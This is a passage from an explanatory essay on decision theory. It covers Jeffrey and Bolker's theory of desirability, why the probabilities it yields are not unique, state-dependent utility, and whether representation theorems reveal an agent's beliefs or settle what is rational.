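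Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks we can apply a theory to real decisions only if the theory has it. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only when the outcomes settle everything you care about. Jeffrey's doesn't need such specific outcomes, because the desirability of "a sunny day at the beach" already takes into account your uncertainty about how the day would go. Savage had to rely on judgement to choose a small world, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer whether the description is coarse or fine.

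The desirability of an act is likewise an average over the ways it might turn out, using probabilities conditional on the act. Say you enjoy smoking and are deciding whether to quit:

| | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 1 |
| Quit | 9 | 0 |

If the probability of a long life is 0.4 given that you smoke and 0.7 given that you quit, then

smoke: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6
quit: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3

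and quitting is better. If we treated the two columns as Savage's states, his axioms would require you to smoke, since smoking is better in each column. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Savage would need different columns, perhaps describing how your body is disposed to react to smoking. Jeffrey can use the table as it is. But because his formula contains only conditional probabilities, it would also favour quitting in the lesion case, where smoking is harmless.

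Bradley points out that Jeffrey's theory also requires the agent to know less. To describe taking an umbrella as a function from states to outcomes, you would have to know which features of the wind and rain ensure that you stay dry. In Jeffrey's theory, you only have to judge how likely you are to stay dry if you take the umbrella. You also don't have to rank acts that nobody could perform.

### Averaging and impartiality

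Like Savage, Bolker requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. His two distinctive axioms concern disjunctions.

Averaging requires that if A and B are incompatible and you rank A at least as high as B, then "A or B" ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. If you prefer A to B, then "A or B" must rank strictly between them. For example, a day at the beach can't be better news than every way the day might go, or worse news than all of them. Bradley compares the motivation for averaging with that for P2, but considers averaging much weaker. Unlike P2, averaging doesn't require your preference between two prospects to stay the same when we replace a part they share, and the choices Allais described don't directly violate it.

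Impartiality applies when A and B are incompatible and you rank them equally. Suppose you also rank "A or C" equally with "B or C" for some proposition C that is incompatible with both and ranked above or below them. Then you must rank "A or D" equally with "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with A and B.

Konek illustrates this in seminar slides with a draw of a coloured ball. You get nothing if the ball is blue or red, and £100 if it is green or brown. "Blue or green" is better news the more likely green is compared with blue. So if "blue or green" and "red or green" are equally good news, blue and red must be equally likely. In that case, "blue or brown" and "red or brown" must also be equally good news.

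This argument makes impartiality look reasonable only to someone who already evaluates disjunctions by weighting their parts by probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Jeffrey conceded the point, writing that "the axiom is there because we need it" and that our prior belief in the result we want to derive justifies it. In *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) calls impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles" and compares it to the parallel postulate in geometry.

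Bolker's notes also explain that, without impartiality, a ranking that satisfies averaging can still have a numerical scale on which "A or B" falls between A and B, but the weight of A in this average might depend on how good B is. Impartiality is equivalent to the condition that each proposition has the same weight in every disjunction, and these weights are the probabilities. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker describes the rankings that satisfy averaging alone as too general for decision theory.

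### Propositions without smallest parts

The theorem also requires the set of propositions to be a Boolean algebra, which means that it contains the negation of every proposition in it, and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. Bolker's algebra must also contain disjunctions of infinitely many propositions, and it must be atomless, which means that every proposition in it except the contradiction divides into two more specific ones. The usual justification for atomlessness is that we can divide any proposition, however specific, according to whether a coin would land heads or tails if somebody tossed it.

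The smoking table doesn't meet this demand, so we would have to add an endless series of coin tosses, as with Savage's omelette. Yet an agent who considered only the four possibilities in the table could still maximise expected desirability. Atomlessness is therefore structural by Suppes's tests, much like the small events of P6. Elliott notes that, as a result, the ranking can't include a proposition that is true in only one possible world.

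Finally, the ranking must be continuous. Suppose each proposition in a sequence implies the next, and the sequence's limit is A. If A ranks strictly between B and C, then all the propositions from some point in the sequence onwards must also rank between B and C. The same must hold if each proposition follows from the next.

We can now state the theorem, which Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved as a piece of pure mathematics. If a ranking of the propositions in such an algebra, leaving out the contradiction, is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies averaging and impartiality, then there are a probability function P and a function U such that

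A ≿ B exactly when U(A)/P(A) ≥ U(B)/P(B).

U is a signed measure, which means it is additive like a probability but can be negative and need not total 1. The desirability of A is U(A)/P(A), which obeys Jeffrey's formula because U and P are both additive. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) interprets the result for Jeffrey's theory. Unlike Savage's P, Bolker's P is additive even for infinite sequences of incompatible propositions.

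### From desirabilities to a ratio of probabilities

Once we have desirabilities, we can calculate probabilities from them. Suppose that A and B are incompatible, A has desirability 10, B has desirability 0, and "A or B" has desirability 4. By Jeffrey's formula,

4 = (10 · P(A) + 0 · P(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)),

so 4 · P(A) + 4 · P(B) = 10 · P(A), and P(A)/P(B) = 4/6 = 2/3. "A or B" lies closer to B because B is more likely. In general,

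P(A)/P(B) = (des(A or B) − des(B)) / (des(A) − des(A or B)).

If A and B are equally desirable, this becomes 0/0, and we need a third proposition. Suppose A and B both have desirability 0 and C has desirability 10. If "A or C" has desirability 5, then A is as likely as C. If "B or C" has desirability 2, then B is four times as likely as C, and therefore four times as likely as A.

All this assumes that we know the desirabilities, but we have to derive them from the same ranking as the probabilities, and a ranking gives only an order. Savage avoids this difficulty by using bets to find the probabilities before the utilities. In Bolker's theorem we have to find both at once, and usually more than one pair fits the ranking.

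### Why the probabilities are not unique

Suppose that all you care about is whether you win a prize. Let A be the proposition that you win and B the proposition that you don't. Here are two descriptions of you:

| | P(A) | P(B) | des(A) | des(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second description | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | −2 |

In both cases, "A or B" is certain to be true and has desirability 0. Another proposition, C, might be that the judge smiled at you. If, in the first description, the probability that you win and C is true is 0.3, and the probability that you lose and C is true is 0.1, then C has desirability (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.5. In the second description, every way of winning is 3/2 times as likely as in the first, and every way of losing is half as likely, so the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. The desirability of C is then (0.45 × 2/3 − 0.05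 × 2) / 0.5 = 0.4.

C's desirability has changed, but its position in the ranking hasn't. In general, a proposition with desirability d in the first description has desirability d / (1 + d/2) in the second. This increases with d when d is between −1 and 1, so all propositions have the same order in both descriptions. But in the first, you think winning and losing are equally likely, while in the second you think winning is three times as likely as losing.

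The ranking shows that the judge's smile is good news, so you think you're more likely to win if the judge smiled. But it doesn't show how likely you think you are to win before you learn whether the judge smiled. In this example, for any probability of winning strictly between 0 and 1, some description with that probability fits the ranking.

Bradley gives the general rule. If P and U represent a ranking, the other pairs that represent it are exactly those of the form

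P′ = cU + dP
U′ = aU + bP

where ad − bc > 0, cU(T) + d = 1 for a proposition T that is certain to be true, and P′ is positive for every proposition in the ranking. The new desirability of a proposition is then

des′ = (a · des + b) / (c · des + d).

If c is 0, then d is 1, so P′ = P and we have changed only the unit and zero point of desirability, as we could in Savage's theorem. The prize example has a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. Bolker calls this form of uniqueness "weird" in his notes and contrasts it with the classic kind.

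The ratio of 2/3 depended on the numbers we started with. Suppose that propositions that are certain to be true have desirability 0 and that every proposition has a desirability above −10. If we set c to 1/10 and leave a, b and d at 1, 0 and 1, then A, B and "A or B" have desirabilities 5, 0 and 20/7 instead of 10, 0 and 4. The ratio P(A)/P(B) becomes 4/3. So the same ranking is compatible with A being either less or more likely than B.

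This holds beyond the example. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite a result of the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas, which implies that if two different probability functions both represent the ranking, there is some pair of propositions for which they disagree about which is more likely. But they agree about which of two propositions is more likely whenever you rank the two equally. The transformation multiplies the probability of each proposition by c · des + d, so propositions with the same desirability have the same multiplier, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

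The probability becomes unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. For P′ to be positive, c · des + d must be positive for every proposition. If desirability has no upper limit, c can't be negative, and if it has no lower limit, c can't be positive. Without either limit, c must therefore be 0, and P′ = P. If desirability has either limit, c can be nonzero, so the probability isn't unique.

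Jeffrey's theory allows unbounded desirabilities because it doesn't require the agent to rank gambles whose expected desirability would be infinite. However, Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons why nobody's preferences should be unbounded, so he expects non-uniqueness to be the normal case. Economists have mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps largely because they have traditionally wanted to infer beliefs from preferences alone.

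### Adding a ranking of confidence

Joyce sees the non-uniqueness as a sign that preferences alone can't determine a person's beliefs. Your preference ranking requires you to be more confident in X than in Y only if every probability function that represents the ranking gives X the higher probability. For other pairs, you could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still have incoherent beliefs. You might be more confident in X than in Y and also in not-X than in not-Y, which no probability function allows.

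Joyce rejects the reply that you have no beliefs beyond those your preferences reveal, because it makes your ability to have opinions depend on how strong your preferences are. On that view, someone with mild preferences couldn't compare the likelihoods of certain propositions, but could if the gap between the best and the worst were larger for them. Joyce says that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely.

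Joyce's repair gives the agent a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is that they are true. Under de Finetti's axioms, this ranking must be complete and transitive, must place a tautology above a contradiction, and must not change when we add the same proposition to both sides of a comparison, provided it is incompatible with each. Savage derived the last property from P2, whereas Joyce imposes it directly on belief. Joyce also adds a continuity axiom from Villegas and two conditions that link confidence to preference.

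The first of these identifies the propositions in which you have no confidence. If you don't rank X and Y equally, but you do rank Y and "Y or X" equally, then you must be no more confident in X than in a contradiction. The second is a stronger form of impartiality. Suppose Z is better than X and Y, and X is at least as good as Y, but "X or Z" is worse than "Y or Z". Since X isn't worse than Y, this must be because Z is less likely given "X or Z" than given "Y or Z". You are therefore required to be more confident in X than in Y.

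Under these conditions exactly one probability function fits both rankings, and desirability is unique apart from its unit and zero point. Joyce's proof shows how little has to come from the confidence ranking. With the scale set so that certain propositions have desirability 0, and with a = d = 1 and b = 0, the only thing left to find is c, and a single probability is enough. Suppose we start with the first description in the prize example and learn, by comparing your confidence in winning with your confidence in various results of coin tosses, that your credence in winning is 3/4. Then

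c = (3/4 − 1/2) / (1/2 × 1) = 1/2,

which gives the second description and fixes your credences in all other propositions. A theorem in Joyce (1999) uses preference and probability in a similar way, but under suppositions.

Bradley's repair instead adds conditional propositions of the form "if X, then Y" to the algebra. The ranking of these propositions makes the probability unique without a separate ranking of confidence. Joyce objects that this repair assumes that for any X and Y there is some Z such that you are indifferent between X and "Y and Z". He objects similarly to Savage, whose constant acts guarantee that we can attach equally good prizes to any two events. If he is right, Savage's uniqueness result is stronger only because it assumes that people have many more preferences than they do. But Joyce's own repair also requires far more opinions than anyone has, because it needs a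 complete ranking of confidence over an atomless algebra. Its advantage is that it states its assumptions about belief directly, rather than through assumptions about preference.

### Can you have a credence in what you are about to do?

Because acts are propositions, Jeffrey's agent has credences about them, including the acts it is choosing between. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella was worth −0.7 and leaving it −3. The agent also ranks "I take it or I leave it", which averaging places between the two. If the desirability of this proposition is −1.62, the agent's credence that it will leave the umbrella is 0.4, because 0.6 × (−0.7) + 0.4 × (−3) = −1.62.

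The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation. Wolfgang Spohn, another philosopher, thought it absurd to have credences about things you can bring about as you please. He also argued that these credences play no part in rational decision-making, so a decision theory has no reason to include them.

Spohn saw that his view also rules out some credences about outcomes. If your credence that you will get wet is 0.3 if you leave the umbrella and 0 if you take it, then an overall credence of 0.12 that you will get wet implies a credence of 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 that you will leave it. So if you can't have a credence about the act, you can't have an overall credence about getting wet either.

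Other arguments for the same view rely on measuring credences by bets. If you bet that you will take the umbrella, you can win by taking it, so the odds you accept may not show what you expected to do. Elliott finds these arguments weak, and regards the argument about decision-making as among the strongest. He replies to it that we can have attitudes that a decision doesn't need. In Savage's theory, how much you would like it to rain makes no difference to which act you should choose, but you can still prefer dry weather. Elliott knows from experience that he usually chooses a drink with caffeine, and sees no reason to stop expecting this while he is choosing.

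He also argues that Spohn's view conflicts with conditionalisation, the standard rule for changing credences when you learn something. Today you can be confident that you will have coffee tomorrow, and tomorrow evening you can be confident that you had it. If Spohn is right, you must lose this credence while you are choosing and then regain it, which conditionalisation doesn't allow.

Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz go further than Elliott and argue that credences about your own acts are often necessary for deliberation. Rabinowicz also suggests a compromise, in which you have these credences but can't use them to decide what to do.

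Elliott seems right that credences about acts exist, since you don't forget your own habits when you face a choice. But Spohn has a point that you don't need them to compare acts. The desirabilities of taking and leaving the umbrella depend only on what is likely given each act, so they stay at −0.7 and −3 whether your credence in leaving it is 0.4 or 0.04. Someone who rejects credences about acts can therefore still choose the act with the highest news value. But they can't use Bolker's theorem to justify this, because the theorem also requires a ranking of "I take it or I leave it" and "I get wet", and the desirability of both depends on how likely you are to leave the umbrella.

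The ranking includes only propositions with a probability above zero, so once you are certain that you will take the umbrella, the theory can't rank taking it above leaving it.

### Savage and Jeffrey compared

| | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | all functions from states to outcomes | all propositions it regards as possible |
| Probabilities used to evaluate an act | unconditional probabilities of states | probabilities given the act |
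| Must states be independent of acts? | yes | no |
| Main axioms besides completeness and transitivity | P2, P3, P4 | averaging, impartiality |
| Structural demands | constant acts, small events | atomless algebra |
| Do the agent's acts have probabilities? | no | yes |
| Probability function | unique | usually not unique |
| Utility or desirability | bounded, unique except for unit and zero point | may be unbounded, usually less unique |
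| Effect of a coarser description | may change the answer | none |

The two formulas evaluate different things, so they are less directly opposed than the table suggests. Bradley shows that we can express one of Savage's acts in Jeffrey's framework as a list of conditionals, such as "if the egg is good, there is a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, there is no omelette". Given certain assumptions about conditionals, the desirability of this list equals the act's expected utility in Savage's theory. But "I break the egg into the bowl" is a different proposition from the list. Learning that you broke the egg might be evidence about whether it was good, and Jeffrey's formula takes that evidence into account.

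## Do the theorems show what an agent believes?

Savage and Bolker each prove that we can represent a suitable preference ranking with a probability function. This doesn't show that the function gives the agent's credences, even in Savage's case, where only one function will do, because a description can fit an agent without being true of it. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could likewise represent a cash machine as a bank clerk who never gets tired, although no such clerk exists. Something more has to be true for the agent to actually have the credences we represent it as having.

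### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

Preferences that fit the expected utility rule also fit other rules, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out. In his example, the agent's degree of belief in a proposition is

b = 9p + 1,

where p is its probability in the usual representation. This scale runs from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a certainty. Suppose two events can't both happen, and p is 0.3 for one and 0.4 for the other. Then b is 3.7 for one and 4.6 for the other. The probability that one of them happens is 0.7, which makes b 7.3 for the disjunction. But 3.7 and 4.6 add up to 8.3, so b isn't additive, and dividing every value by 10 wouldn't make it so.

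An agent with these degrees of belief needs a different rule to arrive at the same preferences. For each state, it multiplies the utility of the outcome by b and then subtracts that utility once. With p = 0.3 for rain, the umbrella example becomes

take: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × (−1) − (−1)) = −6.3
leave: (3.7 × (−10) − (−10)) + (7.3 × 0 − 0) = −27

Both numbers are nine times what they were before, and so is the number for every other act. The two descriptions therefore always give the agent the same preferences.

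An obvious reply is that b is just p in different units. Someone who gives rain a 30 per cent chance doesn't disagree with someone who gives it 0.3. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that the laws of probability are fixed, and b breaks them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* answers that credences are psychological states, which we represent with numbers just as we do lengths. The fact that b breaks the laws shows something about the person only if there is just one correct way to assign the numbers.

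We normally measure lengths with numbers that add up when we lay two planks end to end, but we could instead give each plank the number 2 raised to its length in metres. A two-metre plank would get 4, a three-metre plank 8, and the two end to end 32, which is 4 × 8. This replaces addition with multiplication without changing anything about the planks. Similarly, Zynda's b combines mutually exclusive events by adding their values and subtracting 1, so that 3.7 and 4.6 give 3.7 + 4.6 − 1 = 7.3. The comparison with lengths seems right, and it means that b on its own isn't a serious rival to p.

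However, Zynda thought that anyone who says p and b represent the same beliefs because they yield the same preferences must say the same of every other measure that yields those preferences under some rule. Only what all these measures have in common would then be real. He argued that they share only the order from least to most likely, so on this view degree of belief is "a purely ordinal notion".

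Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves too little. We could no longer say that someone considers rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. Yet these differences seem to explain behavior. You would stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien almost without thinking, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your credences in those two claims are much closer together.

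*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* rejects the demand for common properties. Our two scales for planks don't share addition, but it is still a fact about planks that two metres and three metres make five. The paper instead asks whether we can translate one whole decision theory into the other. Zynda's b passes this test, which requires each credence and each utility to have a counterpart that we can calculate from its value alone, and any of the credences to still be combinable with any of the utilities.

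The squared probabilities from earlier are a harder case. Suppose someone's degrees of belief are 0.09 for rain and 0.49 for dry weather, and she also has a liking for risk. Some economists have proposed rank-dependent utility theories for agents like her. In these theories, the agent starts from an act's worst outcome and gives weight to the chance of something better, and the weight depends on both her degree of belief and a separate attitude to risk. If she weights chances by their square roots, then

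take: −1 + √0.09 × 1 = −0.7
leave: −10 + √0.49 × 10 = −3

which is exactly how someone with credences of 0.3 and 0.7 and no special attitude to risk would value the two acts. But these are two different people. If her attitude to risk changed and her beliefs stayed the same, her preferences would change, and the other person has no such attitude to lose. So even if we dismiss 9p + 1 as notation, a complete ranking of acts can fail to distinguish between real differences in belief.

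### When money is worth more in the rain

The descriptions so far agree about which of two events is more likely. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published a problem in which descriptions disagree even about this, while keeping both ordinary probabilities and the expected utility rule.

The rule multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the outcome there, so we can increase one and reduce the other without affecting the product. Suppose the usual representation gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each. Change these to 1/4 and 3/4, multiply every utility by 2 if it rains, and multiply every utility by 2/3 if it stays dry. For any act that yields x in the rain and y in dry weather,

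1/4 × 2u(x) + 3/4 × (2/3)u(y) = 1/2 × u(x) + 1/2 × u(y).

If we change an agent's probabilities and adjust her utilities in each state to compensate, every act has the same expected utility as before, so the ranking is the same. Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether we promise her £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather equally likely, and money equally useful in both. Or she may think dry weather is three times as likely, but money is three times as useful in the rain because she will need a taxi.

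We could have chosen almost any other probabilities. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general method. If p and q both give every state a positive probability, we can replace p with q and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) without changing any act's expected utility. The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem at least fixes which of two equally desirable propositions is more likely, but here p and q can disagree about which of any two states is more likely.

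Savage's axioms can't exclude the second description, because they are conditions on the ranking. P3 excludes some agents whose utilities depend on the state, such as a person who prefers a bathing suit if the picnic is by the water and a tennis racket if it isn't. It allows the second description because multiplying utilities by a positive number never reverses a preference between two outcomes. The woman still prefers more money to less in any weather, which is all P3 requires. The uniqueness clause in Savage's theorem therefore means that only one probability function fits the ranking *if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state*. The economist Edi Karni calls this assumption a convention and observes that it has no implications for choice.

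Savage might tell us to describe the outcomes more precisely, as he did with the picnic. But even if "£10 when it rains" and "£10 when it's dry" are different outcomes, we can multiply their utilities by 2 and 2/3 as before.

Baccelli also explains an example with two currencies, following Schervish and his colleagues. Suppose a crown will be worth one dollar if the left wins an election and three dollars if the right wins. Someone is indifferent between receiving a given number of dollars if the left wins and the same number if the right wins. If we assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins, her credence in each result is 1/2. Given the exchange rates, she must also be indifferent between three crowns if the left wins and one crown if the right wins. If we instead assume that an extra crown is worth the same to her whoever wins, her credence is 1/4 that the left will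 win and 3/4 that the right will. Both sets of bets satisfy the axioms, and both give a "unique" probability. To choose between them, we would need to know which currency, if either, keeps its value for her whatever the result, and we can't learn that from her bets.

In Ramsey's method, the traveller's indifference shows a credence of one half only if the train's advantage over walking is as great after a draw as after any other result. Baccelli objects that we can't discover this from the traveller's choices, so the method, like Savage's, assumes that utilities don't depend on the state.

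One possible solution is to study agents who can influence which state occurs, a situation economists call moral hazard. Suppose the woman will receive the same sum whatever the weather, and can make rain more likely. If money is equally useful to her either way, she has no reason to do so, whatever the sum. If it is three times as useful in the rain, she has a reason, and it gets stronger as the sum grows. But Savage's framework leaves out acts that change how likely a state is.

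Many economists working on the problem believe that moral hazard is the only way to identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli disagrees. He thinks that agents who don't maximise expected utility may reveal more about their beliefs even without moral hazard. If he is right, the problem is worst for expected utility maximisers, the agents Savage's theorem describes. We could also ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is. Some economists accept verbal reports as extra data, but this gives up the aim of deriving beliefs from choices alone.

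### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg use a story to show how an agent's preferences can fail to reflect his beliefs. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, so his preferences satisfy the axioms. Then a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now nearly certain that a particular act would endanger Irene Adler, and he very much wants her in danger. Yet he prefers the act that keeps her safe, and he performs it. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe what he thinks or wants.

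You may doubt that this could happen, because perhaps someone who dependably protects Adler can't count as wanting her harmed. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a premise to the theorem, about either how minds work or what "belief" means. They are right, so the story shows that people who accept such a premise need a separate argument for it, but it doesn't refute them.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that no premise of this kind works. If the premise is an empirical claim, we have no good reason to believe it. If it is true by definition, it isn't about the beliefs we wanted to understand.

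The strongest empirical claim, that people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting functions describe their actual credences and utilities, doesn't fit how people behave. Many would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Many would leave the room rather than brush a cockroach off the desk, even though they know it is harmless. You can always invent utilities to fit such choices, such as a special delight in cheap groceries, but then utility is only the part of a preference that belief doesn't explain.

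A more cautious claim is that the functions are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories approximate human choices better, including the prospect theory of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A third claim is only that the functions *would* describe us if we did satisfy the axioms. There is no evidence for or against this claim, because nobody has studied such people. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

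If we instead defined "credence" as the number that the theorem provides, people who violate the axioms would have no credences, although they are plainly more confident of some things than of others. Meacham and Weisberg also consider whether the new concept is a better replacement for the ordinary one, but a replacement should apply to most of the same cases, and this one applies to hardly anybody. The definition would also make it trivial that people with credences maximise expected utility, which does not help anyone trying to prove that they should.

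Their case against the approximate claim seems weaker than the rest. A crude measurement, such as a kitchen scale's, can be useful even when a better theory exists. But they are right that an approximation can't serve as a definition, which is what many philosophers wanted the theorems to provide.

### Functionalism and interpretation

Functionalists hold that a mental state is a belief because of its role, such as what typically causes it and what it causes. Elliott uses the name "preference functionalism" for the view that we can characterise credences largely in terms of preferences. He counts Ramsey, Savage and the philosopher Patrick Maher among those who hold it. On this kind of view, the link between preference and credence is part of what we mean when we say that someone is confident of something, rather than a psychological discovery or an arbitrary definition.

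Maher holds a strong version, on which ascribing probabilities and utilities to people is essentially a way of interpreting their preferences. If that is all it is, Holmes can't have changed his beliefs and kept his preferences. Nor can there be a fact about whether the woman thinks rain is unlikely or finds money more useful in the rain, since her preferences are the same in both cases. This is hard to accept, because if she thinks rain is unlikely, rain will surprise her, and she will tell a neighbour who asks about the weather that rain is unlikely. Joyce's Buddhist without desires is another difficulty for the strong version.

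Lewis held a more moderate version, which Elliott sets out and largely accepts in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021). Radical interpretation means working out what a person believes and desires from the physical facts about them and their surroundings. Lewis thought we do this with our everyday theory of the mind, in which sensory evidence changes beliefs, and beliefs and desires together lead to choices. He took this theory to resemble expected utility theory. On his view, we give each brain state the interpretation that best fits what it *typically* does, even if it does something else in some individuals.

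Lewis's version can make sense of Holmes. Suppose the blow leaves him in a brain state that typically leads people to put Adler in danger, but for some reason doesn't in his case. A follower of Lewis can then agree that Holmes has Moriarty's beliefs and desires, and still hold that belief is conceptually connected to choice. Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma doesn't obviously rule out this connection, because the connection isn't a stipulation and doesn't require anyone to satisfy the axioms perfectly. But on this view preferences only partly fix credences, and evidence also matters.

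Lewis thought that even together, an agent's evidence and choices leave far too many possibilities for what the agent believes and wants. Suppose Karl sends a cheque to a famine charity abroad and never hears what became of it. We would normally say that he expects the money to feed people and wants them fed, but his behaviour fits equally well with his expecting the money to make the famine worse and wanting that.

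Elliott's model represents beliefs as probabilities of possible worlds and desires as values of those worlds. In this model, we can build the second interpretation from the first. We pair each world in which the people eat with one in which they starve but Karl does and experiences exactly the same things. Within each pair, we swap the two worlds' probabilities and also swap their values. Sending the cheque has the same expected value as before, because we are adding up the same numbers in a different order. This remains true whatever evidence Karl receives.

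Lewis's solution was that only the most eligible systems of beliefs and desires are genuinely possible. Some people similarly appeal to simplicity to choose between representations. Simplicity favours p over 9p + 1, but if those are two notations for the same beliefs, the choice matters little. It also favours utilities that are the same in every state. But if a woman really does need a taxi when it rains, her utilities vary with the state, and the simpler description of her is false. Simplicity may give us a reasonable first guess, but the theorem doesn't show that the guess is right.

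Savage derived a single probability function from choices alone, given his assumption about utilities. Elliott argues that this doesn't really conflict with Lewis's view, because "choice" means something different in the theorems than it does for Lewis. We can see Karl put an envelope in a postbox, but Savage's theorem starts from preferences between functions from states to outcomes, so to apply it we have to decide which function Karl's choice represents. It might be the act that feeds people if the cheque arrives, or the act that starves them if it arrives. To decide, we need to know what Karl thinks would follow from posting the envelope, which is part of what we were trying to find out. Elliott concludes that theorems like Ramsey's and Savage's have little direct relevance to radical interpretation.

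### Using preferences as evidence

We can still learn about people's credences from their preferences. If credences help to cause preferences, preferences are evidence about credences, along with what people say and what they have seen. The theorems make this evidence more exact, provided we are entitled to assume that the agent chooses roughly by expected utility, that we have described the options as the agent sees them, and that each prize is worth the same to the agent in every state. Ramsey used his theorem in this way.

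Even then, we measure only some of the agent's credences. Elliott calls a model of an agent's credences complete if it implies that the agent has no others, and partial if it leaves this open. Savage's probability function is at best a partial model, because it covers only events, which are sets of states.

We could find out how likely the woman thinks rain is by promising to pay her the £10 a month later, when it will no longer matter to her whether today was wet. If she still doesn't mind which side of the bet she takes, her credence in rain is probably about one half. If she now prefers to bet on dry weather, the taxi was probably the reason for her earlier indifference. But to draw either conclusion, we have to know something about taxis and about her that we can't learn from her ranking of bets.

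## Do the theorems show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility?

Preferences may be only indirect evidence of what people believe, but philosophers have also used the theorems to argue about how people *ought* to believe and choose. The argument goes like this:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility for some probability function and some utility function.
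3. Therefore, a rational agent has credences that obey the laws of probability, and maximises expected utility.

Premise 2 is the theorem, so it is not in dispute. Premise 1 is harder to defend because it covers every axiom in the proof, including the structural ones. Even if both premises are true, they imply only that we can *represent* a rational agent as maximising expected utility, which is weaker than the conclusion.

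### Asking only for extendible preferences

Savage's proof assumes that you have more preferences than anyone does, so a defender of the argument can instead use Bradley's weaker requirement that your preferences be extendible. They are extendible if we could add the preferences you lack, without changing any you have, so that the ranking satisfies all the axioms.

This makes premise 1 more plausible but weakens the conclusion. In the raffle example, your preferences put your credence in rain between 0.29 and 0.31. One way of extending them gives 0.295 and another gives 0.305. The theorem applies to the extended rankings, and your own ranking is only the part they share. So the argument now shows only that at least one pair of functions agrees with your preferences. It doesn't show that you should have an exact credence, or what you should choose when the extensions disagree.

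Extendibility is still a real constraint. We saw that a ranking of events in a world with five states can have all the usual properties of "more likely than" although no probability function matches it. If the states are a, b, c, d and e, such a ranking can include these four preferences between bets that pay £1:

| You prefer a bet on | to a bet on |
|---|---|
| a or c | d |
| a or d | b or c |
| c or d | a or e |
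| b or e | a, c or d |

Each state appears equally often in both columns, so the four bets on the left together pay the same as the four on the right, which is £2 if the state is a, c or d, and £1 if it is b or e. Yet you prefer every bet on the left to its partner. No ranking that satisfies Savage's axioms could include these preferences, and they look like a mistake. But extendibility is only as compelling as the axioms the extended ranking must satisfy. Someone who rejects P2 has no reason to want preferences that can be extended to satisfy it.

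### The Allais choices

P2 tells you to ignore what two acts have in common. Many people don't do this in the choices that Allais devised, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out with dollar prizes. Suppose you will draw one of 100 tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
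| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk a certain million, but prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize. L1 and L2 differ only on the first eleven tickets, and so do L3 and L4. On those tickets, L3 is the same as L1, and L4 is the same as L2. So P2 requires anyone who prefers L1 to L2 to prefer L3 to L4.

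We can also show that no utilities fit these preferences. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million have utility x. Then

L1 above L2: 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x < 1.1
L4 above L3: 0.1x > 0.11, so x > 1.1

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised choices that raise a problem for credences instead. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they bet on whatever they think more likely, they must consider black both less likely and more likely than red, which no probability function allows.

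### Regret as part of the outcome

Defenders of P2 can reply that we have described the outcomes too crudely. If you choose L2 and draw ticket 1, you get nothing, know that you gave up a certain million, and regret it. If this outcome is different from simply getting nothing, L2 and L4 no longer match on the first eleven tickets, so P2 doesn't apply.

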